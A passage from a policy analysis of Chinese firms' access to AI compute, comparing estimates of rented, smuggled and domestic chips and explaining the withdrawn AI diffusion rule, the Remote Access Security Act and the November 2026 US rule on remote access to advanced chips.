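The total depends almost entirely on the percentage used in that last division. It would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%. Corvino based the percentage on conversations and on the range that others commonly suggest.

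The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 chips he divides by 20% already include spare inference chips and training chips waiting between runs. If 20% is the share of all chips working at a given moment, he should have divided only the number of working chips. On his figures, about 237,000 chips are working on inference and 34,000 on training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, about half his answer.

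#### What does the agreement show about rentals?

Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare results until they had finished, so the match was not deliberate. It doesn't necessarily confirm that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, the difference between Corvino's 2.8 million and Zakaria's count of 1.8 million chips inside China.

But the same subtraction gives about 100,000 at the bottom of Corvino's range and 3.8 million at the top, which is hardly narrower than King's range. If the idle chips were counted only once, Chinese demand would be smaller than the stock inside China, and Chinese companies would not need to rent any chips. They clearly do rent chips, so this result mainly shows that the demand-side method is of little use for measuring rentals. Corvino's method doesn't separate work done on rented chips from work done on owned ones either.

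Corvino's training estimate is more useful. If all Chinese training needs about 128,000 H100-equivalents, it would use only an eighth of the capacity that Zakaria thinks Chinese companies rent. Either they use most of the rented chips for something else, or Corvino's figure is too low. The first explanation is plausible because ByteDance and Alibaba have many users abroad, and the second because DeepSeek V3 took unusually little computing power to train and is now an old model.

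### Chips that Chinese companies own

Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as Oracle's and is not included in the figure for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that most of the largest American technology companies rent out part of their computing power. Epoch AI estimates Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips using the revenue that Nvidia reports for China.

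Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), used indictments and investigative reporting to find evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the computing power China had made itself or imported legally, which implies a total of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources.

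Because much smuggling is never discovered, their estimate of the true amount is higher, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the 1.2 million gives nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside China, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million. However, the two counts are not independent, because Zakaria took many of his figures for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

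Undetected smuggling is again the hardest part to estimate. Zakaria's simulation originally put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000. News of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China then raised his estimate by 30%, to 312,000.

In September, Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to likely users in China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips, a total that matches the customs figure for Megaspeed.

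Adding estimates of rented and smuggled chips together could count Megaspeed's imports twice. Its known imports come to about 240,000 H100-equivalents, if half were Blackwell chips and the rest were similar to H100s. Chinese customers could have rented the chips if they stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, but any that were moved to China were smuggled. The error from double counting could be as large as a quarter of Zakaria's estimate for rentals.

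Chinese official figures provide a rough check on these totals. In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) cites an official figure of 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2025, measured at 16 bits, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. (An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.) A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the speaker also meant 16-bit operations. China is unlikely to have doubled its capacity in six months, so the two figures probably use different definitions. But the later figure is not far from the estimates by Zakaria and Epoch AI.

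### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The blog The Substrate forecast how many chips China would acquire during 2026, not counting rentals. Its central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so that equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million.

Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 were expected to make up about 60% of the total, or 480,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend chips would add about 25%, or 200,000. The remaining 120,000 would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories had illegally made for Huawei through intermediaries. The Substrate expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to limit Huawei's output more than a shortage of processors would.

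The forecast depends most on Chinese companies importing about 480,000 H200s. King wrote that licenses were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so at least seven customers would have to buy them. According to Zakaria, regulatory uncertainty was still holding up the orders in spring 2026. If the orders remain held up, China will acquire less than half of what The Substrate expected, and Chinese companies will have more reason to rent.

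In October 2026 the South China Morning Post reported a forecast that also covers rentals. ServerNews's Russian summary of the story, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud"), attributes the forecast to IFP. IFP put remote access at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Over the same period, the total computing power available to China would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million.

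On these figures, rentals would provide more than 40% of the growth, and their share of the total would rise from 22% to 32%. (The 2.8 million for rentals in 2027 is easy to confuse with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which was for all Chinese computing power in early 2026.)

IFP's estimate for rentals in 2026 is almost the same as Zakaria's, but its estimate for everything else is twice as high, at 3.6 million. The later date explains only part of the difference, because adding The Substrate's forecast for all of 2026 to Zakaria's count gives only about 2.6 million. IFP must have assumed considerably more legal imports, smuggling or domestic production. It probably did not expect much more from Huawei, since its range for the company's 2026 output, as reported by the Hudson Institute, was only 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents.

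IFP expected American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million. If all the rented chips are American designs, 2.9 million of these would be inside China. Zakaria counted only about 900,000 there in spring 2026, so the forecast requires a very large increase in imports or smuggling as well as in rentals.

The forecast for rentals was out of date within weeks. On November 9, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners now faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. A neocloud that builds for a single Chinese tenant could not meet this quota.

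A week later the US government announced the November 2026 rule. According to 虎嗅网's *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (2026) ("China cannot build its AI industry as an overseas customer of Nvidia"), serving Chinese customers from a cluster with a TPP above 12 million may now require a license. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, and all the named clusters in these estimates exceed it. Unless the government approves most applications or providers widely ignore the rule, rentals will probably be well below 2.8 million at the end of 2027 and could easily be lower than in 2026.

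### The estimates in one unit

All figures in the table below are in H100-equivalents. Figures marked with an asterisk are conversions or follow from other published numbers.

| Estimate | What it counts | Date | Central figure | Range | Rentals included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | Rentals reported in the press | May 2026 | 670,000 | None given | Only rentals |
| King, upper bound | All chips available to rent worldwide | End of 2025 | 9 million | None given | Only rentals |
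| ChinaTalk, remote access | Known clusters, plus an allowance for unknown ones | Early 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Only rentals |
| IFP, remote access | Foreign cloud capacity | 2026 | 1 million | Not reported | Only rentals |
| IFP, remote access | Foreign cloud capacity | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | Not reported | Only rentals |
| Epoch AI, legal and domestic | Chips bought legally or made in China | End of 2025 | 1.2 million* | None given | No |
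| Epoch AI, smuggling | Chips smuggled into China | End of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | No |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China | Legal, smuggled and domestic chips | Early 2026 | 1.8 million* | None given | No |
| Chinese official figure | AI computing capacity in China | June 2025 | 800,000* | None given | Probably not |
| The Substrate | Chips acquired during one year | 2026 | 800,000* | 375,000 to 1.5 million* | No |
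| ChinaTalk, supply side | All computing power | Early 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | Chips needed for all Chinese AI work | Early 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.9 to 5.6 million | Not separated |
| IFP, total | All computing power | 2026 | 4.6 million | Not reported | Yes |
| IFP, total | All computing power | 2027 | 8.8 million | Not reported | Yes |

The three estimates of what Chinese companies rented in 2026 range from 670,000 to 1.03 million. They are closer together than the evidence justifies, because all three probably rely on many of the same news reports about the same few companies.

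Counting chips in H100-equivalents also hides differences in quality, as Corvino argued in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their peak speed is low. But their high memory bandwidth makes them better for inference than that number suggests. Much of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia consists of Blackwell chips, which are among the best available for training, so rentals are probably more useful for training large models than their share of the total implies.

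### What data would narrow the range?

The most useful figure would be the share of each large cloud company's computing power that goes to customers headquartered in China. Zakaria asked the four major American providers for it, and none would tell him. King wasn't aware of any provider that shared it with the US government. Even a rough percentage would help a lot, because one percent of King's 9 million H100-equivalents is 90,000, about the size of ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani.

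Nvidia may already have much of the information for the neoclouds. It says it vets its cloud partners before shipping hardware, and a quota for non-Chinese customers would be hard to enforce without knowing who the customers are. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS began mapping Chinese companies' rentals abroad in the summer of 2026. License applications under the November rule should give BIS better data, and it could publish a total without naming any company.

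The Oracle cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor is the best site to investigate, because it had the largest effect on Zakaria's result. Analysts would need to know both how many chips are running there and how many the contract allows. Records of what happened to Megaspeed's imports would improve estimates of both rentals and smuggling.

Measuring how much of the rented capacity goes to training would require usage records from the clusters themselves. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy almost constantly for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day, so an operator could often distinguish training from serving users by power consumption alone.

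## What would the AI diffusion rule have done, and what followed its withdrawal?

The AI diffusion rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. It would also have required many data centers to get US permission before renting chips to Chinese companies for the largest training runs. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next 18 months, the US had no rule aimed at ordinary commercial rentals.

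The AI diffusion rule was the first serious American attempt to limit what Chinese tenants could do with chips abroad. Its import caps would probably have affected them more than its conditions on renting.

### Who could have bought chips?

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It made exceptions based on the buyer's location and headquarters, which sorted countries into three groups.

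The rule gave the United States and 18 partners the easiest access to chips. The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based and operating in these places could generally buy chips without a license after certifying how they would use them. China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo stayed under the existing rules, under which BIS presumed it would refuse license applications.

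Every other country fell into a middle group. It included Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese companies do most of their renting, as well as the Gulf states, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. Buyers there had three main ways to get chips, each with its own limit. The table converts these limits into H100s, at about 15,800 TPP per chip.

| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
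|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, if the country's government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Validated national operator, per company and country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Validated national operator, per company and country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

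Under the small-order exception, the exporter had to ship directly to the owner and report the shipment to BIS. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, so a company could not raise its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Companies headquartered in China could not use the exception in any country. A cluster of 1,700 H100s running at 40% utilization would need more than four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of training run that BIS was trying to control.

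Larger orders would have needed a license. BIS would normally have approved applications until a country reached its cap and refused them after that. Chips that had arrived before 2025 wouldn't have counted toward the cap.

Two of the deals described earlier would together have exceeded Malaysia's ordinary three-year cap, which was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The 249 racks that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered in July 2025 come to at least 717 million TPP, about 90% of the cap. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s comes to about 1.3 billion TPP, which exceeds the cap on its own.

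### The conditions for larger operators

A data center company could build on that scale in Malaysia only if BIS had vetted it in advance as a validated end user. BIS offered two versions of this status.

The rule would have let companies from the United States and its 18 partners apply for a universal authorization to build in most of the world. They could have put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those 19 places, and no more than 7% in any one of the other countries. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Oracle, which runs a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, could therefore have kept no more than 7% of its total in Malaysia.

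Other companies, except those based in China or another embargoed country, could apply for a national authorization, which covered one country at a time. These companies' chip limits were scheduled to rise every quarter through 2026. BIS set the limits to keep each operator's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models were expected to need. Chips bought under a national authorization did not count toward the country's cap, and several operators could qualify in the same country.

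The security conditions banned windows in server rooms and required each site to have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to remove any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and to account for their chips twice a year. National operators also had to give customer lists to BIS and explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

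The rule's ownership requirements would have been a problem for some companies that serve Chinese tenants. An operator had to be free of Chinese control or influence, as judged by the standards for American defense contractors, and had to report Chinese shareholders and certain debts to Chinese companies. BIS would probably not have approved an application from Megaspeed, given its financial ties to Alibaba.

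### What could Chinese companies still have rented?

The rule would have restricted Chinese companies' chip rentals only when the chips were used to train a closed model (one whose weights the developer doesn't publish) with at least 10²⁶ operations.

The restriction relied on promises from the chips' owners. A company in Norway or Japan that wanted chips without a license had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before renting them out for such a run to any company based outside the 19 favored places. Validated operators had to accept the same condition. As with the headquarters test, a Chinese developer could not have avoided the limit by signing through a Singapore subsidiary. The limit applied equally to Indian and Emirati developers.

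BIS attached the condition to the purchase of the chips, so it did not have to claim that renting them was an export, and its 2009 letter on cloud computing could stay in place.

Most of the known rentals would have been well within the limit of 10²⁶ operations. A month of training in the hard-drive case would have used about a fortieth of that. Nscale's 2,304 B200s in Norway would need about a year and a half at 40% utilization to reach the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia could reach it in about five weeks, so the condition would have affected that cluster.

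BIS wrote that validated operators could rent out chips for inference (running trained models), and that this would be prohibited only if the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore have leased a very large Malaysian cluster from a validated operator to serve users abroad. The operator would have had to trust the company not to train a large model there, or monitor it.

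The small-order exception had no rental condition of its own, but BIS added a general warning for any provider that helped a company from outside the 19 places train a model above the threshold. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If it didn't ask and the customer exported them illegally, the provider risked being treated as an accomplice. The warning also applied to data centers in the United States, which the earlier controls had not covered.

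The rule's restrictions depended on providers knowing who their customers were and what they were training. The rule would have barred validated operators from training even part of a controlled model, but a developer could have split a training run among several data centers, and each operator would have seen only its own share of the work.

### Could the finished model have gone to China?

The AI diffusion rule's most original feature was its control on model weights. It would have made the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations a controlled item, like a chip, so exporting them would generally have required a license.

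Suppose Alibaba had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia. Under the AI diffusion rule, sending the model's weights to Hangzhou would have required a US license, which BIS would have refused by default. The US government doesn't ordinarily control files that a Chinese company produces in Malaysia, but US law covers some foreign products made with controlled American technology. BIS extended this principle to AI models by treating the data center as a factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product.

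BIS used the threshold to try to predict which models would be dangerous, since it considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities. It saw no point in controlling smaller models, because their weights were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

#### The exemption for published weights

BIS did not control weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. It said it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the benefits of publishing weights to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks "for now".

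This left a large gap in the rule, because several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their main models. A developer could have trained a model of any size in Malaysia, published the weights from there, and then downloaded them in Beijing. Sending the weights to China for testing first would arguably have required a license, because they would not yet have been public.

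It is less clear whether a validated operator could have accepted the training job. The ban covered closed models, and every model is unpublished during training. But BIS said that none of the conditions should prevent "intentional publication of model weights", so an operator could probably have argued that a tenant's plan to publish was enough. If the tenant changed its mind, the operator would have risked being found in violation of the ban.

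Published models could also have raised the threshold above which closed models needed a license. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. If a Chinese company had published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer have needed a license. The exemption was sensible, because there is little reason to steal a model weaker than a free one, but it meant that successful models published by Chinese companies would have gradually weakened the control.

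### The objections

The rule drew protests from industry and US partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia and Oracle publicly criticized it as soon as it appeared, and the European Commission objected to how it divided EU members.

The allies had a good case against the caps. Only 10 of the EU's 27 countries were in the favored group, so a buyer in Germany could order any number of chips while Poland, a NATO member with no obvious record of sending chips to China, had a national cap. BIS replied that the caps were flexible, since governments could double theirs by promising to protect the chips and large operators could avoid the caps altogether through validation. This was true, but friendly governments would still have had to negotiate with Washington for chips they had previously bought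 freely.

Companies also had reason to worry about the paperwork. BIS expected only about 800 additional submissions, which seems low for a worldwide license requirement on a product in such high demand. It put the rule into effect without the usual prior consultation, but delayed compliance for four months so that companies could prepare and comment.

The commercial objection to the rule was that countries unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Nvidia still uses this argument against export controls in general. It says the controls made it give up the Chinese market and warns that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next", The Next Web reported in August 2026. The warning is less convincing for the near term, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers. It is more convincing over a decade, if buyers who cannot rely on American supply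 help pay for an alternative.

BIS justified worldwide controls by citing, as it had in 2023, Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries. If it had tightened the rules for Malaysia alone, buyers could have moved to Indonesia. That is a reasonable argument for controlling exports to many countries, but a weaker one for capping countries such as Switzerland and Portugal, where there was little sign of such purchases.

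The rule would have been an indirect way to limit Chinese companies' training abroad. It would have burdened chip buyers in more than a hundred countries while still letting Chinese companies rent chips for all but the largest training runs. Its caps would still have reduced the supply available to those companies by making chips scarce in the countries where they rented.

### The two-step end

In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told the agency not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Companies would have had to start complying on May 15. BIS said it would write a replacement but gave few details about it.

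The instruction not to enforce the rule did not repeal it. The worldwide license requirement remained in the regulations, and exporters had to rely on the government's word that it would not be enforced. Morrison Foerster also noted that parts of the rule had codified or reinforced older BIS guidance, and that lawyers could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

BIS tried at least once to clear this up. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows such filings. The government's regulatory agenda said BIS intended to remove portions of the diffusion rule and issue "a more streamlined framework". The blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS withdrew the new rule on March 13, but its author did not know why.

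BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its new rule on remote access. The removed parts included the country caps, the small-order exception and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, two provisions remain. One lets private companies outside China receive controlled chips for development, manufacturing or storage, but not for training models. The other extends US export rules to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so the US government needs a rule of this kind to control sales from there to Malaysia.

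Without the control on model weights, a Chinese company that has trained a closed model abroad can generally send it to China without a US license. BIS now focuses on the chips used for training.

### What did the May 2025 guidance cover?

When the government abandoned the diffusion rule, it also issued a warning about military uses. BIS's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dated May 13, listed three activities that might need a license:

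- shipping advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies based in China or another embargoed country;
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, knowing that the new user will train models for such companies;
- providing support or services as an American person or company, knowing that they may help train models for such companies.

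This BIS list applied only to people who also knew that the model would serve a weapon of mass destruction, a military intelligence agency or a related purpose. A Malaysian provider could still legally rent chips to Alibaba to train a shopping assistant.

The guidance made it somewhat riskier for companies to plead ignorance. BIS warned them not to "self-blind" and published a separate list of warning signs. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thought the statement put cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers might be training models for military intelligence or weapons, which could allow BIS to claim in some cases that a provider had known about a violation. The threat to blacklist foreign companies that had broken no rule probably worried providers more, because BIS would not need to prove what they had known.

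The new statement also covered chips that a provider already has. These chips don't move and may not change owners, but BIS said that a change in their use or user could count as a transfer. BIS called the statement an update to its previous opinions, and it was beginning to argue that how a data center uses its chips can matter as much as where it keeps them.

Even so, the statement did not restrict most of the market. It did not mention inference, limit the size of training runs or require providers to report their Chinese customers. It also gave companies no practical way to find out whether a commercial model would later be put to military use.

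### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered regulating remote access more directly. The 2018 export control law does not explicitly address it, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the exports, reexports and transfers that the government can already regulate.

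According to an automated summary by the tracking service BillTrack50, remote access means a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location. The access could be deliberate or negligent, but it would have to pose a serious risk to national security.

The bill would let BIS require licenses for rentals but would not itself ban any. BIS would have to decide which customers, chips and amounts of computing to cover. This power would still go further than anything in the diffusion rule, because BIS would not need to base its intervention on a shipment or a promise made at the time of one. It could regulate access to chips in Texas that have never been exported, and to chips that reached Malaysia years ago without any conditions.

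The House of Representatives strongly supported the Remote Access Security Act. Its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0 on April 9, 2025, two days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*. The full House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill received 94% of the votes cast.

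The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to its Banking Committee, which already had a companion version. Republican McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced that version in December 2025, joined by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chris Coons. The Senate had passed neither version by early December 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act may be moving through Congress as part of the annual defense bill. In IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Senator Jim Banks said that the defense bill included export control legislation from McCormick, Cotton and others. McCormick and Cotton both sponsor the act, but Banks did not name it in the remarks IANS quoted, and he could have meant other bills. Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so inclusion would greatly improve the act's chances.

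The Cloud Security Act, a narrower proposal that two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

### The August 2026 review

While the Senate waited, BIS's enforcement arm began reviewing how Chinese AI companies used Nvidia hardware abroad, Bloomberg reported in August 2026. The review started a few days after a White House official accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of using restricted chips in Thailand.

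Officials were drawing up one list of countries with black markets that moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, according to The Next Web's summary of the report. The first list was ordinary work for an enforcement office, but remote use was generally legal. It is unclear from the report whether the officials were preparing a new rule or looking for rentals that were really disguised sales.

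The administration had already hesitated several times. The Commerce Department had shelved draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. President Trump had allowed exports of the H200 chip to China, where his own officials said smugglers were sending it. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company could reasonably have concluded from this that its leases in Southeast Asia were safe for a while.

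There was also some doubt about BIS's power to act. Its authority developed around physical goods, and The Next Web described it as unclear whether the agency could police cloud contracts without the new law. BIS's power over chip sales was much less in doubt, and the diffusion rule had already made those sales subject to conditions on renting. BIS took a similar approach in November, without waiting for the Senate.

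## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access require?

Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a foreign data center now needs a US license if they know the data center will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule took effect on November 19, 2026, have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, unless the recipient is American-owned.

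BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect first and BIS is taking comments afterward. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the document is 132 pages long, and the Commerce Department used the 2018 export control law to issue it without consulting the public. The same law shields export rules from most of the court challenges companies can bring against other regulations, so commenting is probably their best chance of changing this one. BIS also made the unusual announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

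The text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence".

### The license requirement for data centers

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips for use in a data center that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company that meets the headquarters test, such as Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP in total.

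BIS called the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since the headquarters test already covered shipments to Chinese-owned companies themselves. The rule still regulates the movement or transfer of chips, not the rental service.

The requirement applies to people who have "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips, which includes awareness that a particular use is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if someone ignores obvious facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A distributor that sells 5,000 chips to a new Malaysian neocloud without asking about its customers can't safely plead ignorance. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

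Whether an exporter breaks the rule depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster. If a Malaysian company honestly plans to serve local banks and a year later decides to rent most of its chips to Alibaba, the exporter has not broken the rule, but the Malaysian company would need a license before making the change. BIS treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. The license requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that bought them secondhand and had no part in the original export. Without this requirement, a neocloud could import its chips first and look for Chinese tenants later.

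The rule covers "direct or indirect" access and computing that a data center provides "to or for" a Chinese company. It probably applies to rentals through a reseller and to a contractor outside China that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

The controlled items are the chips, the servers and other computers that contain them, and related software and technology. They include the somewhat weaker class of data center chips that BIS defined in 2023, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

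American export rules generally don't cover a product made abroad if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't use this exemption when someone in the supply chain knows that the chips are going to a data center covered by section 744.24, so building an American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't free it from the rule. Losing the exemption will seldom change the outcome, because the chips usually account for well over a quarter of an AI server's price.

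Rentals inside the United States still seem to be legal without a license, because the rule covers only exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS described its target as computing power in "foreign data centers". Regulating rentals in the United States would probably require the Remote Access Security Act.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

Aggregate TPP is the sum of every chip's TPP. BIS has told license applicants to calculate it this way, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

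If a chip has different TPPs at different bit lengths, the export regulations use the highest. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 15,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 60,000 (15,000 × 4) and a limit of 200 chips. Its peak speed on dense 16-bit numbers, 2,500 trillion operations per second, would give a TPP of 40,000 and a limit of 300 chips. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so under the 200-chip limit a data center could rent two full racks to Chinese customers without a license, but not three.

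The largest training run that fits under the limit follows from the FLOP formula. For H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 trillion operations per second

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips under the limit | 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
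| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | 200 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The GB300 does worst in this table because its high TPP reflects its speed on 4-bit numbers, which is little help to a developer training in 16-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, needed somewhat more than this. A common estimate of the FLOP in a training run is six times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, times the number of parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest 90-day run on H100s under the limit is about 70% of that. DeepSeek reports that the training took 2.788 million chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed as an H100. On 760 of them, that would take about five months, which is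 also longer than 90 days.

A Chinese developer willing to wait could therefore still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 abroad without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, though such a model would be fairly modest by late 2026. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which the diffusion rule would have restricted rentals, would take more than ten years on 760 H100s.

The threshold limits the computing capacity that Chinese customers can use at once, not the total computing they use over time. Renting them 10,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, but renting them 700 for a year does not, even though the year's rental provides about 25 times as much computing.

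Almost any rental reported in the news would exceed the limit. The 300 servers in the hard-drive case, one of the smaller rentals with a known size, would be about three times the limit if they held H100s. Rentals under the limit are large enough for a university group or a startup that adapts existing models.

#### Which chips count together?

Law firms' summaries of the rule leave unclear whether its limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined. If ten Chinese startups each rented 100 H100s in the same building, they would exceed the limit together, but none would come close to it alone. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing for Chinese "companies" and suggests that operators consider separating Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's, which implies that the ten rentals count together. But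 Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. Adding the rentals together seems the safer reading for a data center operator.

BIS also combines "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could give one developer 700 H100s in each of five nearby buildings and connect them by fiber to make a cluster of 3,500.

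Large cloud companies may find the provision awkward because they often run a region's data centers as a single system. If a company's sites in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia are linked, its Chinese customers might have to share one allowance of 760 H100s across all three countries. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for comments.

The rule is harder to apply when the sites belong to different companies. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of two neoclouds and connect the clusters itself. The two sites would probably be linked data centers in substance, but each neocloud might not know about the other rental. If the developer kept the clusters separate and used them for different experiments, it would probably stay under the limit at both.

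### Running models, and the exception for recommendations

BIS wrote that it wants to keep the chips from being used for "training or running" advanced models, so inference also counts toward the limit, which it did not under the diffusion rule. A provider needs a license for a large rental even if its Chinese tenant only runs finished models for customers in Jakarta.

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for a social media feed. BIS reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception is very useful to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommending videos, and to Chinese online retailers that sell abroad.

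A tenant could lease a hall under the exception to recommend videos and then use it to train a language model, because the same chips can do both. An operator that relies on the exception has to know what its tenant is running, while for other large rentals to Chinese companies it mainly has to know who the tenant is.
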